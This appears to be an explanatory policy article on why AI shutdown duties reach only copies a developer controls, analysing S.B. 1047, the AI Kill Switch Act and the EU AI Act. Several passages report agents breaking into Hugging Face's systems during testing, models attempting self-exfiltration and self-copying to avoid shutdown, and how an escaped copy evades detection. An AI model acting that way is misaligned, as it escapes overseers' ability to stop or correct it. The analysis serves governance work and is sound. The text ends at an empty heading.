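# Why a duty to shut down an AI developer's own copies cannot reach copies outside its control

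## What a copy of an AI model is and how one is shut down

A shutdown duty is a legal duty on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to be able to stop the model, or to stop it when an authority gives the order. It is popularly called a kill-switch mandate, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress in July 2026. Like a document, an AI model can exist in many copies, and its developer can stop only those on its own computers or on computers whose owners must follow its instructions. If someone steals a copy, or downloads one that the developer has published, that copy can keep running after the developer has done everything the law requires.

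### Weights, inference and copies

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs made of many simple units with connections between them. During training, a developer runs a very large number of examples through the network and adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs improve. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Training produces a file of numbers, the weights, which record the strength of each connection.

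Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. When a person types a question into a chatbot, a computer that holds the model's weights uses them to calculate a text reply. The calculation does not change the weights, so the same file can serve millions of requests.

A copy of an AI model is one stored or running set of its weights. The weights are expensive to produce but cost little to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive. Copies of the same model are identical, so a stolen copy works as well as the developer's own on suitable hardware.

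Developers routinely make many copies of their models. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights during inference, describes models as running across rented processors, shared data centres and sites in different regions. Even a developer that has never lost a file must therefore keep track of copies in many places, some of which belong to other firms.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change them by further training, called fine-tuning. The result is a derivative, a new file with its own copies. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and the derivative then normally stays on the developer's servers. If someone fine-tunes downloaded weights at home, the developer may not know the derivative exists. In distillation, an engineer instead trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model can acquire much of the older one's ability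 but contains none of its weights, so it is not a derivative in the sense used here, and switching off the older model does not affect it.

Weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and even then they only produce output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model produces a request, and the email is sent only if another program with access to an email account acts on that request. An agent program (also called a "scaffold" or "harness") is software that calls a model repeatedly and carries out its outputs with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It is conventional software, far smaller than the weights, and it often runs on a different machine.

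### One request, and four ways to stop it

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to find out why its website is slow and fix the problem. *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how such a job usually runs on three computers, or at least three logically separate ones. A scaffold server runs the agent program, an inference server holds the model's weights, and an execution server runs the code the agent writes.

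The company's request goes first to the agent program, which adds standing instructions and any background material, then sends the whole text to the inference server. The inference server runs the model on that text and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a command that lists the largest files on the website. The agent program reads the answer and can apply a safety check, such as using a second model to check whether the command looks harmful. It then passes the command to the execution server, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the inference server. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is complete or the agent program cannot continue.

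The weights stay on the inference server, and only text goes in and out. Redwood Research gives the example of an agent running on a laptop. The agent program and its commands run on the laptop, while the model itself runs in the developer's data centre. If the agent tried to obtain the weights, it would start from the same position as any outside hacker.

Suppose the repair goes wrong and the agent starts deleting customer records. The model's developer can respond in four ways, which differ in what they leave behind.

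The developer can cut off an agent program's access to the model by revoking the digital key the program uses to identify itself. The program's next request then fails, while every other customer's requests still go through. But commands the model has already returned may still run, and the program itself still exists. Its operator could give it a new key or connect it to another firm's model.

Halting inference goes further, because the model then stops responding to everyone. Every agent program that depends on those servers loses the model at once, including the many doing no harm. Perez points out that the programs themselves keep running, as do any instructions they have already sent to other systems. A deletion command sent a second before the halt will probably finish. The weights remain in storage, and the developer can resume the service later.

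The effect of switching off a server depends on what it runs. If the company switches off the server running the agent program, that agent stops, but the model remains available to everyone else and someone can start the program again on another machine. If the developer switches off an inference server, only the copy on that server stops. Perez adds that cutting the power can damage the logs investigators would need to work out what happened.

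Of the four, only deleting the weights rules out a restart, and only if the developer finds every copy, including backups and the files on rented machines. Deletion does not affect derivatives, which are separate files. Proving the deletion to somebody else is even harder. Barnett, writing about agreements between rival states, argues that verifying the removal of every copy could be infeasible even if a state had removed them all.

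None of these measures restores the deleted records, recalls a message or reverses a payment. Each works through an account, a machine or a file controlled by the developer or, for the agent program's server, by the customer.

### Two events called escape

News reports and policy debates use the word "escape" for two events that call for quite different responses.

In one of them, an agent escapes the environment its developer meant to confine it to and acts on other people's systems, while its weights stay where they were. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged this, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Commentators called the agents "rogue". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour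 far outside what OpenAI intended. Used in that sense, the word does not indicate where the agents' weights were.

As long as the model's weights are on the developer's servers, the agent needs a new response from those servers for each step it takes. Halting inference therefore ends the agent's activity, except for commands already under way and any ordinary software it has left running elsewhere. An agent program that can switch to a different model can also keep going. To halt inference, the developer must know that something is wrong and which of its servers are involved.

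In some cases, a model appears to have left the developer's servers but its weights are still there. A commenter in *but have the weights left the server*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that followed the break-in, described an agent program that moves to an outside machine and uses stolen credentials to keep calling the model on the developer's servers. The developer can still stop this program by halting inference. Redwood Research discusses a related possibility called a rogue internal deployment, in which an unauthorised agent runs inside the developer's own data centre without the usual safety checks. The developer physically controls everything involved, but has difficulty noticing the agent.

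The other event is that the weights leave the developer's control. Once a complete copy is on somebody else's computer, inference takes place there, and the copy can run without a key, an account or any response from the developer. The four measures still work on the developer's own copies but do not affect this one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped from control, describes an agent that runs wholly on its operator's hardware with downloaded weights. Such an agent has no billing relationship with anyone, no third party can see what it is doing, and it leaves almost no traces visible from outside. The study is concerned with published models, but a stolen copy on private hardware would be just as hard to detect.

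### How weights come to leave

Weights can leave a developer's control in four ways. An outsider or an employee may steal them. The developer, or a firm that holds a copy on its behalf, may expose them by accident. A model may copy its own weights to a machine that its developer does not control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The developer may also release them deliberately, by publishing the file or giving it to someone else. Copies that leave by theft, accident or self-exfiltration are escaped copies, and those that leave with the developer's consent are released copies. These routes can overlap, since an attacker might induce a model to copy its own weights.

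The evidence for these routes is uneven. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though some thefts may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed. Self-exfiltration was at first only a forecast. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems, who considered it one of the most important dangerous capabilities to monitor. Agents have since attempted it in controlled tests, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which adds that a frontier system acting on its own would still have to obtain or recreate its weights.

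Deliberate release, by contrast, is common. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published the weights of major models, and OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025. Bengio and colleagues treat releasing weights as irreversible. A hosting website can take the file down, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can pass them on.

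Copies outside their developers' control are therefore already common, and nearly all of them are copies of models whose weights the developer released. As far as the public record shows, this has not yet happened with a model whose weights the developer kept private. It would be serious if it did, because private models are on average more capable than released ones.

### The gap in outline

A controlled copy is one that the developer can stop, either directly or by an instruction that somebody else must obey. Any other copy is an outside copy. Location alone does not decide which kind a copy is. For example, a copy in a rented data centre is controlled if the data centre's owner must switch it off at the developer's request.

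1. A shutdown duty binds the developer, and it requires the developer to act when the time comes to stop the model.
2. At that time, the developer can stop only the copies it controls.
3. An outside copy is one that the developer does not control.
4. So a developer can obey the duty completely while an outside copy keeps running.

The argument holds even if the developer acts in good faith and uses a working off switch within seconds. Heavier fines for disobedience would not help, since nobody has disobeyed.

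The third premise is a definition, and the second follows from what control means. Legislators can change only the first, which contains two choices. One is whom the duty binds. A law could place duties on firms that rent out computers or host model files, which would cover some copies that the developer cannot shut down. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, took a step in this direction by requiring operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability in some circumstances. Such a duty still depends on somebody finding the copy, and it does little about a copy that runs on its holder's own hardware.

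A legislature can also choose when the duty begins. It could require the developer to guard the weights from the day it trains the model, while it still controls every copy. Under this containment duty, the developer would have to keep weights from leaving without permission. The duty comes too late for copies that are already outside the developer's control, and it does not cover publication, because the developer itself permits that. To prevent released copies as well, a legislature would have to restrict the release of weights directly.

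## What shutdown laws and bills require

The wording of a shutdown duty determines which copies it covers. The most explicit duties appear in two American proposals, neither of which has become law. The European Union, South Korea and Vietnam have enacted provisions for stopping AI systems, some of which bind a system's users as well as its developer.

### California's S.B. 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training a "covered model". Until 2027, a model would have counted as covered if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million at the market price of rented computers. Fine-tuning a covered model could have created another one if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

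The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model "controlled by a developer", and the operation of all "covered model derivatives" controlled by a developer. It defined "derivative" unusually broadly to include unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, so a developer could not avoid the duty by moving the file to another machine. But the definition of full shutdown did not cover a copy that no developer controlled, even if it was identical to the original.

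The definition did not require deletion, so a developer could keep the weights in storage. The bill left the decision to shut down largely to the developer. The developer had to write a safety protocol describing the conditions for a full shutdown and then follow it. No official could order a shutdown directly, although the state's attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

A developer carrying out a full shutdown also had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill did not specify how much weight to give this risk. If a hospital network relied on the model to schedule emergency care, for example, a developer might reasonably have delayed the shutdown for that customer until a replacement was ready, and some copies under the developer's control would also have kept running. Perez credits S.B. 1047 as the first proposal to recognise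 that stopping an AI system can itself cause harm.

The limit to controlled copies reached its final form in stages. The California Legislature's April draft had a much broader definition. For its hearing on 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection produced an analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), that printed the bill's definition at the time beside a proposed replacement.

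| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | The model, with all copies and derivatives, on all computers and storage devices in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| 5 June 2024 | The same, but only on machines belonging to or held by the original developer or an operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for some licensed models |
| Committee proposal, 18 June 2024 | Any of: the training, "a covered model", and all derivatives controlled by a developer |
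| Final text, August 2024 | All of: the training, a covered model controlled by a developer, and all derivatives controlled by a developer |

Read literally, the April draft required developers to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop, because "a person" could mean anyone. Its drafters may have meant only the person under the duty, but they did not specify this. The June 5 text specified whose machines the requirement covered. It also made an exception for models available under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated by the parties. An open-source licence is a clear example, since anyone can accept it on standard terms.

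The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. It argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and could be liable for later uses beyond their control, which would make it harder to release models openly. It called the licence exception hard to interpret and insufficient.

The committee responded by proposing control as the test, so derivatives outside the developer's control would not count. The committee explained in its analysis that a developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of in the model itself. Open-source developers could "rest easy", it wrote, because the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch. The committee also closed a loophole in the June 5 text, which would have let a developer copy its model to different hardware and claim that the copy was a derivative,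 exempt from most of the bill.

The proposal covered only those derivatives that a developer controlled, but it still mistakenly placed no such limit on "a covered model". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that the kill-switch provision would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot control models after releasing them. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found it unclear whether she had misread the bill. The limit on derivatives supported her critics, but the unqualified phrase "a covered model" seemed to include released models.

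The final amendments added "controlled by a developer" to the unqualified phrase. They also changed "any" to "all", which made it harder to argue that halting training alone was a full shutdown. Brookings also says that earlier versions of the bill unambiguously required developer control, but this seems inconsistent with the April draft.

The amendments to S.B. 1047 were meant to protect open models, but they also excluded stolen copies from the shutdown duty. The final definition treats a stolen copy like a hobbyist's download because the developer controls neither. The licence exception would have distinguished between them, since a thief has no licence. S.B. 1047 separately required developers to secure the weights against theft. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no court has interpreted its definition.

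### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write detailed shutdown rules and allow DHS to issue emergency orders. Unlike S.B. 1047, it does not limit the shutdown duty to models that a developer controls.

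It applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at current US cloud prices. The definition of an AI system includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously, so it can cover an agent program as well as a model.

A company is a "covered entity" if it operates the technology or a system that incorporates it, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programmatic interface or a similar mechanism. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous calendar year.

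None of these conditions concerns who trained the model. The sponsors describe the bill as a duty on developers, but a firm that hosts another company's model could qualify if it earned enough. A developer that only publishes weights for download probably would not qualify, because downloading a file is different from using a hosted service. A thief running a single stolen copy would be very unlikely to meet the revenue condition. If that condition applies to each model separately, a developer's newest model would not be covered until the year after it had earned $500 million.

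DHS would update these definitions every year and would have to consider, among other factors, how developers make their weights available. It could therefore change how the bill treats open models without new legislation.

Within 90 days of enactment, DHS would have to require covered entities to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. Stop inference.
2. End users' access to the technology.
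3. Suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident or a violation of law or the terms of service.
4. "Shut down such technology."

DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated responses. A company might slow inference, disable one capability, or move a customer to an earlier version before shutting the whole system down. As in S.B. 1047, disruption to critical infrastructure is a factor, but here DHS would consider it when writing the rules.

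The first three capabilities work through the company's own servers and accounts. The fourth is less clear, but it does not appear to include deletion. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights, presumably so investigators could examine them.

#### Emergency orders and their triggers

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require any of the four actions, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve its records and the weights, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order.

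A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would fail. The company could also seek review in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, all of which must occur outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the technology down, or interference with it.
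- Unintended conduct by the technology that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Several of these involve no physical or financial harm, so DHS would not always have to wait for a disaster. The examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without authorisation, disobeys instructions in a setting such as critical infrastructure, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

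That last example is the closest the bill comes to addressing self-exfiltration. A model that has gained access to its weights may not yet have copied them elsewhere, so halting inference could still stop it from doing so.

An emergency order might arrive too late. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident, while a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The developer could act without waiting for DHS, but only if it noticed the access, so its own monitoring would matter more than the government's power to issue an order.

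Theft by a person is not on the list. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights without the model's help, the theft itself would not allow DHS to issue an order. The stolen copy might later cause a covered incident, but any order would go to a covered entity. In most cases, that would be the company the weights were stolen from, and it could not stop the copy.

#### Two readings of "shut down such technology"

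The bill does not define "shut down", so the fourth capability could mean shutting down the company's own service or shutting down the model wherever it runs. Only the second reading would extend the duty to copies outside the company's control.

The text gives good support to the narrower reading. The list of capabilities begins with a covered technology "of such covered entity", and "such technology" refers back to that phrase. A company also falls under the bill because it operates the technology and offers it to others, so it would be natural for the duty to cover that same operation. On this reading, the fourth capability might require the company to switch off agent programs and other processes on its own computers that would keep running after inference stops.

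Under this reading, a shutdown order still doesn't reach copies outside the developer's control. Suppose a model copies its weights to a server abroad, and DHS orders the developer to shut the model down. The developer switches off every copy in its data centres and truthfully confirms that it has carried out the order, while the copy abroad keeps running.

A more literal reading starts from the definition of covered technology, which depends on the computing power used in development, not on where the system runs. A stolen copy has the same development history as the developer's own copies, so it is the same technology, and shutting down "such technology" would mean shutting down all of them. The drafting also supports this reading, because Congress had S.B. 1047 as a model and the sponsors did not adopt its words about control. The fourth capability should also add something to the power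 to stop inference and end access, or there would be no reason to list it separately.

Read literally, the bill requires a developer to stop copies of its model even after the weights have left its control, which it has no means of doing. The bill also requires companies to maintain the shutdown capability at all times, so on this reading a company that could not stop a hypothetical stolen copy would be in breach even before a theft.

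If a covered company hosted a model and also published its weights, it would lose the required shutdown capability as soon as somebody downloaded them. In effect, the duty would ban the largest AI companies from releasing open models. It would be strange for legislators to impose such a ban through four words in a list of technical capabilities, even if they want one.

The narrower reading is therefore more plausible. DHS's rules could remove the doubt by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls, as California did.

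#### Support, objections and prospects

The sponsors mainly argue that no existing law requires developers to maintain a working off switch. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the government's June 2026 action against Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For the latter, the government had to use export law, which the sponsors call an awkward tool for the purpose.

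According to Perez, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The episode supports the sponsors' case for a clearer legal process. Anthropic hosted the models, so cutting off access was enough to stop people from using them.

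Other supporters argue that reliable controls would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared the bill to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. According to Lieu's office, a poll by the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters support a guaranteed shutdown capability.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, cited tests in which models tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. These tests are a good reason to stop a model before it succeeds. But if a copy reached an outside server, none of the first three capabilities would stop it, and the fourth would do so only in theory.

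Critics have pointed to other omissions in the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems available to third parties, so it might not have applied to one of the events its sponsors cite. Its definition of "red-teaming", a form of adversarial testing, requires a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

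Perez objects that the required measures do not cover the physical infrastructure behind an AI system, such as its processors and power supply. The bill also does not specify the order in which a company should apply them. He still considers the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, newly elected as House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. If this Congress ends without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports a kill-switch requirement.

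A competing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stopping development might prevent the company from training a more dangerous model, but it would not affect copies that had already left the company.

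### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The Act's main duties to stop a system apply to those classed as "high-risk", such as systems that help employers choose between job applicants.

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a "safe state", a term the Act does not define. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the button, only the people the deployer has assigned to oversee the system.

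The stop button is part of the system built around the model. If somebody takes the weights and runs them with different software, the new system may have no stop button. Article 14 therefore does not give a model's developer any control over copies outside the developer's systems.

Article 26 adds that a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

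Together, these duties can cover copies outside the model developer's control, because they fall on those who supply or use the systems built on those copies. If a software company downloads an open model and builds a system that screens job applicants, it is the provider of that system and must include the stop function. An employer that uses the system must suspend it if the relevant risk appears. Neither the software company nor the employer needs the model developer's help to do this.

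The Act can also transfer a provider's duties to another company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. Perez warns that if the original provider still runs the model, the duties may pass to a company less able to stop the system. If the new provider instead runs a downloaded copy on its own computers, the duties pass to the company better able to stop that copy. But these rules depend on people who use AI openly and obey the law, so they offer little against a thief or a model that has copied itself to an unknown server.

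#### Recalling a general-purpose model

Article 93 of the Act gives the European Commission a separate power over general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and form the basis of many systems. The Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply can be fined.

Restricting or withdrawing a model limits its future supply but leaves downloaded copies in place. Of the three measures, only recall targets copies already supplied.

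Article 3(16) defines recall of an AI system as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, after the provider has made it available to deployers. The Act does not define recall for models, so applying this definition to a model under Article 93 requires some interpretation.

Returning the product makes little sense for downloaded weights, because a user can send the file back to the developer and still have it. Taking the model out of service or disabling its use would work, but in most cases only the person holding the copy can do that.

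However, the definition covers measures that *aim* at these results, which suggests that a provider could carry out a recall without stopping every copy. It might ask hosting websites to remove the file, tell known users to delete it and end their licences if the terms allow. Car manufacturers similarly recall faulty models by asking owners to bring their cars in, but they can often find those owners through registration records. The developer of an open model may have no list of the people who downloaded it.

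A recall of this kind would still give businesses that rely on the model a strong reason to stop using it, and would make it harder for new users to obtain. People who wanted to keep using it could ignore the request. Stolen copies fit the definition even less well, because the provider never made them available to anyone.

Providers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Signatories agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or not to release it, if they cannot determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The code lists loss of control among those risks and names self-replication as one possible source. For an open model, not releasing it is the most effective of these options, because the provider still controls every copy before release.

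### Korea, Vietnam and the wider survey

Under South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" from a developer, a service provider or a user of the technology if it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. An agency could therefore send a request to somebody running a downloaded model, but it would first have to find that person. The law only allows the science minister to recommend that companies adopt shutdown measures in advance, so a company that had never built any might argue that it had good cause not to comply.

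Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Government agencies can also require a temporary suspension or recall when necessary. Users must report the incident and help with the response. Recalling a downloaded copy would be difficult in practice for the same reason as in the EU.

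Perez looked for provisions on halting AI systems in forty AI governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. He chose instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI and left out those, such as vehicle codes, that happen to apply to it. He recorded whether each one gave a public authority the power to order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required systems to be designed so that they can be halted. He did not count measures against a single user.

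Only seven of the forty contained a binding requirement of any of these kinds: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and the Vietnamese law. S.B. 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act were not among the forty because the survey covered only enacted laws and other adopted instruments.

The count depends partly on how Perez grouped the instruments. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains a stop requirement by his definition. Counting them as one entry would make the result seven out of 28. Perez also acknowledges that the survey does not cover every jurisdiction, but binding stop requirements are still clearly uncommon.

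Of the seven laws, only the EU AI Act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The others affect a service or a particular use of a system. For example, Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a service, but that order would not stop another copy of the model elsewhere. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the system's ability to label AI-generated content. The licensee must then stop using the system. This duty applies directly to the person using the copy, but it arises from a labelling breach, not from danger.

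None of the provisions Perez surveyed addressed the websites from which people download models, the servers that run deployed systems, or the processors and power supply of those servers. A government trying to stop an outside copy would need help from the people who control these resources, because the developer does not control them.

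## When a copy counts as under the developer's control

S.B. 1047 limited its shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer" but did not define control. The term is easy to apply to a copy in the developer's own data centre or on a thief's laptop, but harder to apply to copies on rented machines, copies that business partners run under contract, and copies that customers keep on their own servers. For these, the answer depends on whether control means holding the copy, having the right to stop it, or being able to stop it.

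### Where copies run and who can stop them

| Where the copy is | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data centre | The developer | It halts inference, switches off the servers or deletes the file |
| Computers rented from a cloud company | The developer or the cloud company | The developer uses its account; the cloud company suspends the account or cuts the power |
| A partner's cloud service, which sells access to the model | The partner | It withdraws the model, at the developer's request if their contract says so |
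| A customer's own servers | The customer, and sometimes the developer | The customer switches the model off; the developer needs a remote switch |
| A thief's machine | The thief, or the authorities if they find it | The authorities seize the machine or have it disconnected |
| A server the model reached by itself | The server's owner or the firm renting it out | The owner switches it off after learning of the copy |
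| The computer of someone who downloaded published weights | That person | They stop running the model or delete the file |
| A derivative made by others | Its maker, or the developer if the derivative is on the developer's service | As for any other copy in the same place |

When a developer runs a copy on rented computers, the developer and the company that owns the computers can each stop it without asking the other. In a partner's cloud service, the partner runs the copy and deals with its users, so the developer has to ask the partner to stop it. How quickly the partner must respond depends on the contract.

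A developer that supplies weights to run on a customer's own servers can add a licence check, a small program that contacts the developer and lets the model start only if the developer approves. This works while the customer uses the software as supplied. But the customer holds the weights, and a skilled engineer could run them with other software that has no such check.

Some copies outside the developer's control would be easy to stop once someone found them. If a model copied itself to a university's server, the university would probably switch the server off soon after hearing about it, though the developer could not do this itself. But a thief has strong reasons to hide a copy and keep it running.

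### Possession, legal right and practical ability

Legislators could give "control" at least three meanings. Under a possession test, a developer controls the copies it physically holds. Under a legal-right test, it controls a copy if the holder must obey the developer's demand to stop running it. Under a practical-ability test, it controls a copy if it could get the copy stopped, whether or not it has a legal right to.

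US courts have faced a similar question about documents. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to a lawsuit to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include documents that someone else holds. Federal courts disagree about what counts as control.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied the legal-right test in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999). A plaintiff demanded that an American accounting firm produce documents held by a Swiss firm in the same international network. The court did not order the American firm to produce them, because the Swiss firm was free to refuse. It reasoned that ordering a party to produce documents it has no right to obtain would often be futile.

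The Second Circuit, which covers New York, goes further. In *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da Capo Al Fine* (2007), it held that a court may require a party to produce documents if the party has access to them and the practical ability to obtain them, and the other side cannot get them. Some courts that use the legal-right test also require a party that cannot obtain the documents to tell the other side who has them.

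These tests show how judges might decide which copies a developer controls. But judges developed them for lawsuits, and a court interpreting a shutdown law could choose a different one. A shutdown also has to include every copy the developer controls, whereas a party can usually satisfy Rule 34 by producing one copy of a document.

| Where the copy is | Possession | Legal right to demand a stop | Practical ability to stop it |
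|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rented computers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Partner's cloud service | No | If the contract grants it | Usually, while the partner cooperates |
| Customer's own servers | No | If the contract grants it | If a remote switch works or the customer cooperates |
| Thief's machine | No | No, only a right to sue | No |
| Server the model reached | No | Usually not | Only if someone finds it and the owner helps |
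| Public download | No | Rarely, depending on the licence | No |
| Derivative made by others | Only on the developer's machines | If a contract or licence grants it | Usually only on the developer's service |

A test of control based on who owns the hardware is too narrow to be useful. A developer could avoid most of the shutdown duty by renting its computers, even though it could still stop every copy on them within minutes.

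Under the legal-right test, whether a copy counts as controlled depends on the developer's contracts. Suppose a developer licenses its weights to a bank abroad and keeps the right to order the bank to shut down its copy. That copy counts as controlled, even if the bank ignores the order and the developer needs a year in a foreign court to enforce it. If the developer never asks for that right, the same copy falls outside the duty.

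Under this test, a court would probably treat a stolen copy as outside the developer's control. The developer may well have a legal claim against the thief, and a court could order the thief to stop, but a right to sue does not let the developer stop the copy on demand. The Ninth Circuit's concern about futile orders also applies even more strongly to a thief than to a Swiss accounting firm.

The practical-ability test comes closest to the purpose of a shutdown duty, but its results are harder to predict. A partner that has always cooperated might refuse once withdrawing the model would be expensive. The test must also count only lawful methods. A developer's engineers might be able to break into the server where an escaped copy is running, but a shutdown duty should not require them to commit a computer crime.

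The definition of a controlled copy used so far combines the last two tests and requires the developer's methods to be lawful. It always covers copies on computers the developer owns or rents. It also covers copies held by partners and customers if a contract or a working remote switch lets the developer shut them down. A partner's habit of doing the developer favours is not enough. A stolen copy or an ordinary public download is not controlled under any of the tests, so the choice of test mainly affects copies held by partners and customers.

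### Whether a modified copy is the same model

Suppose someone downloads published weights and fine-tunes them for an afternoon on legal documents. The new file differs from the original, but the model can still do nearly everything it could before. If a law treated two copies as the same model only when their files matched, a trivial change would be enough to avoid it.

A law could instead treat any model made from the original weights as the same model. S.B. 1047 largely did this, but it gave a developer's duties to any company whose fine-tuning was expensive enough to create a new covered model. This is reasonable, since a company that spends more than $10 million on retraining a model usually knows more about the result than the original developer does.

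A test based on ability would be much broader. It would cover distilled models, which contain none of the original weights, and might also cover competitors' products. When Anthropic objected to the government's action in June 2026, it argued that other public models had comparable capabilities, according to Perez. If Anthropic was right, an order based on ability alone would have applied to several other companies.

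The identity of AI systems is a problem elsewhere in law too. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection, and ask whether the law should see one agent or eighteen. They argue that the answer matters because legal penalties can influence an AI agent only if they fall on the agent that misbehaved. They also argue that copies of one model can have different goals, so a shared model is not enough to show that they are one agent.

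A shutdown duty has the simpler purpose of stopping people or agents from using a dangerous capability. Two copies with the same weights have the same underlying capability, even if one is booking flights and the other is attacking a bank. Descent is therefore a sensible test for this duty, although it would not settle who is liable for the attack.

If the duty is limited to controlled copies, the developer must stop the derivatives it controls and need not stop the others, whether or not they count as the same model. Whether two versions count as the same model still matters when an authority decides what to name in an order, because an order that names one version could leave a nearly identical version running on the same servers.

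### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

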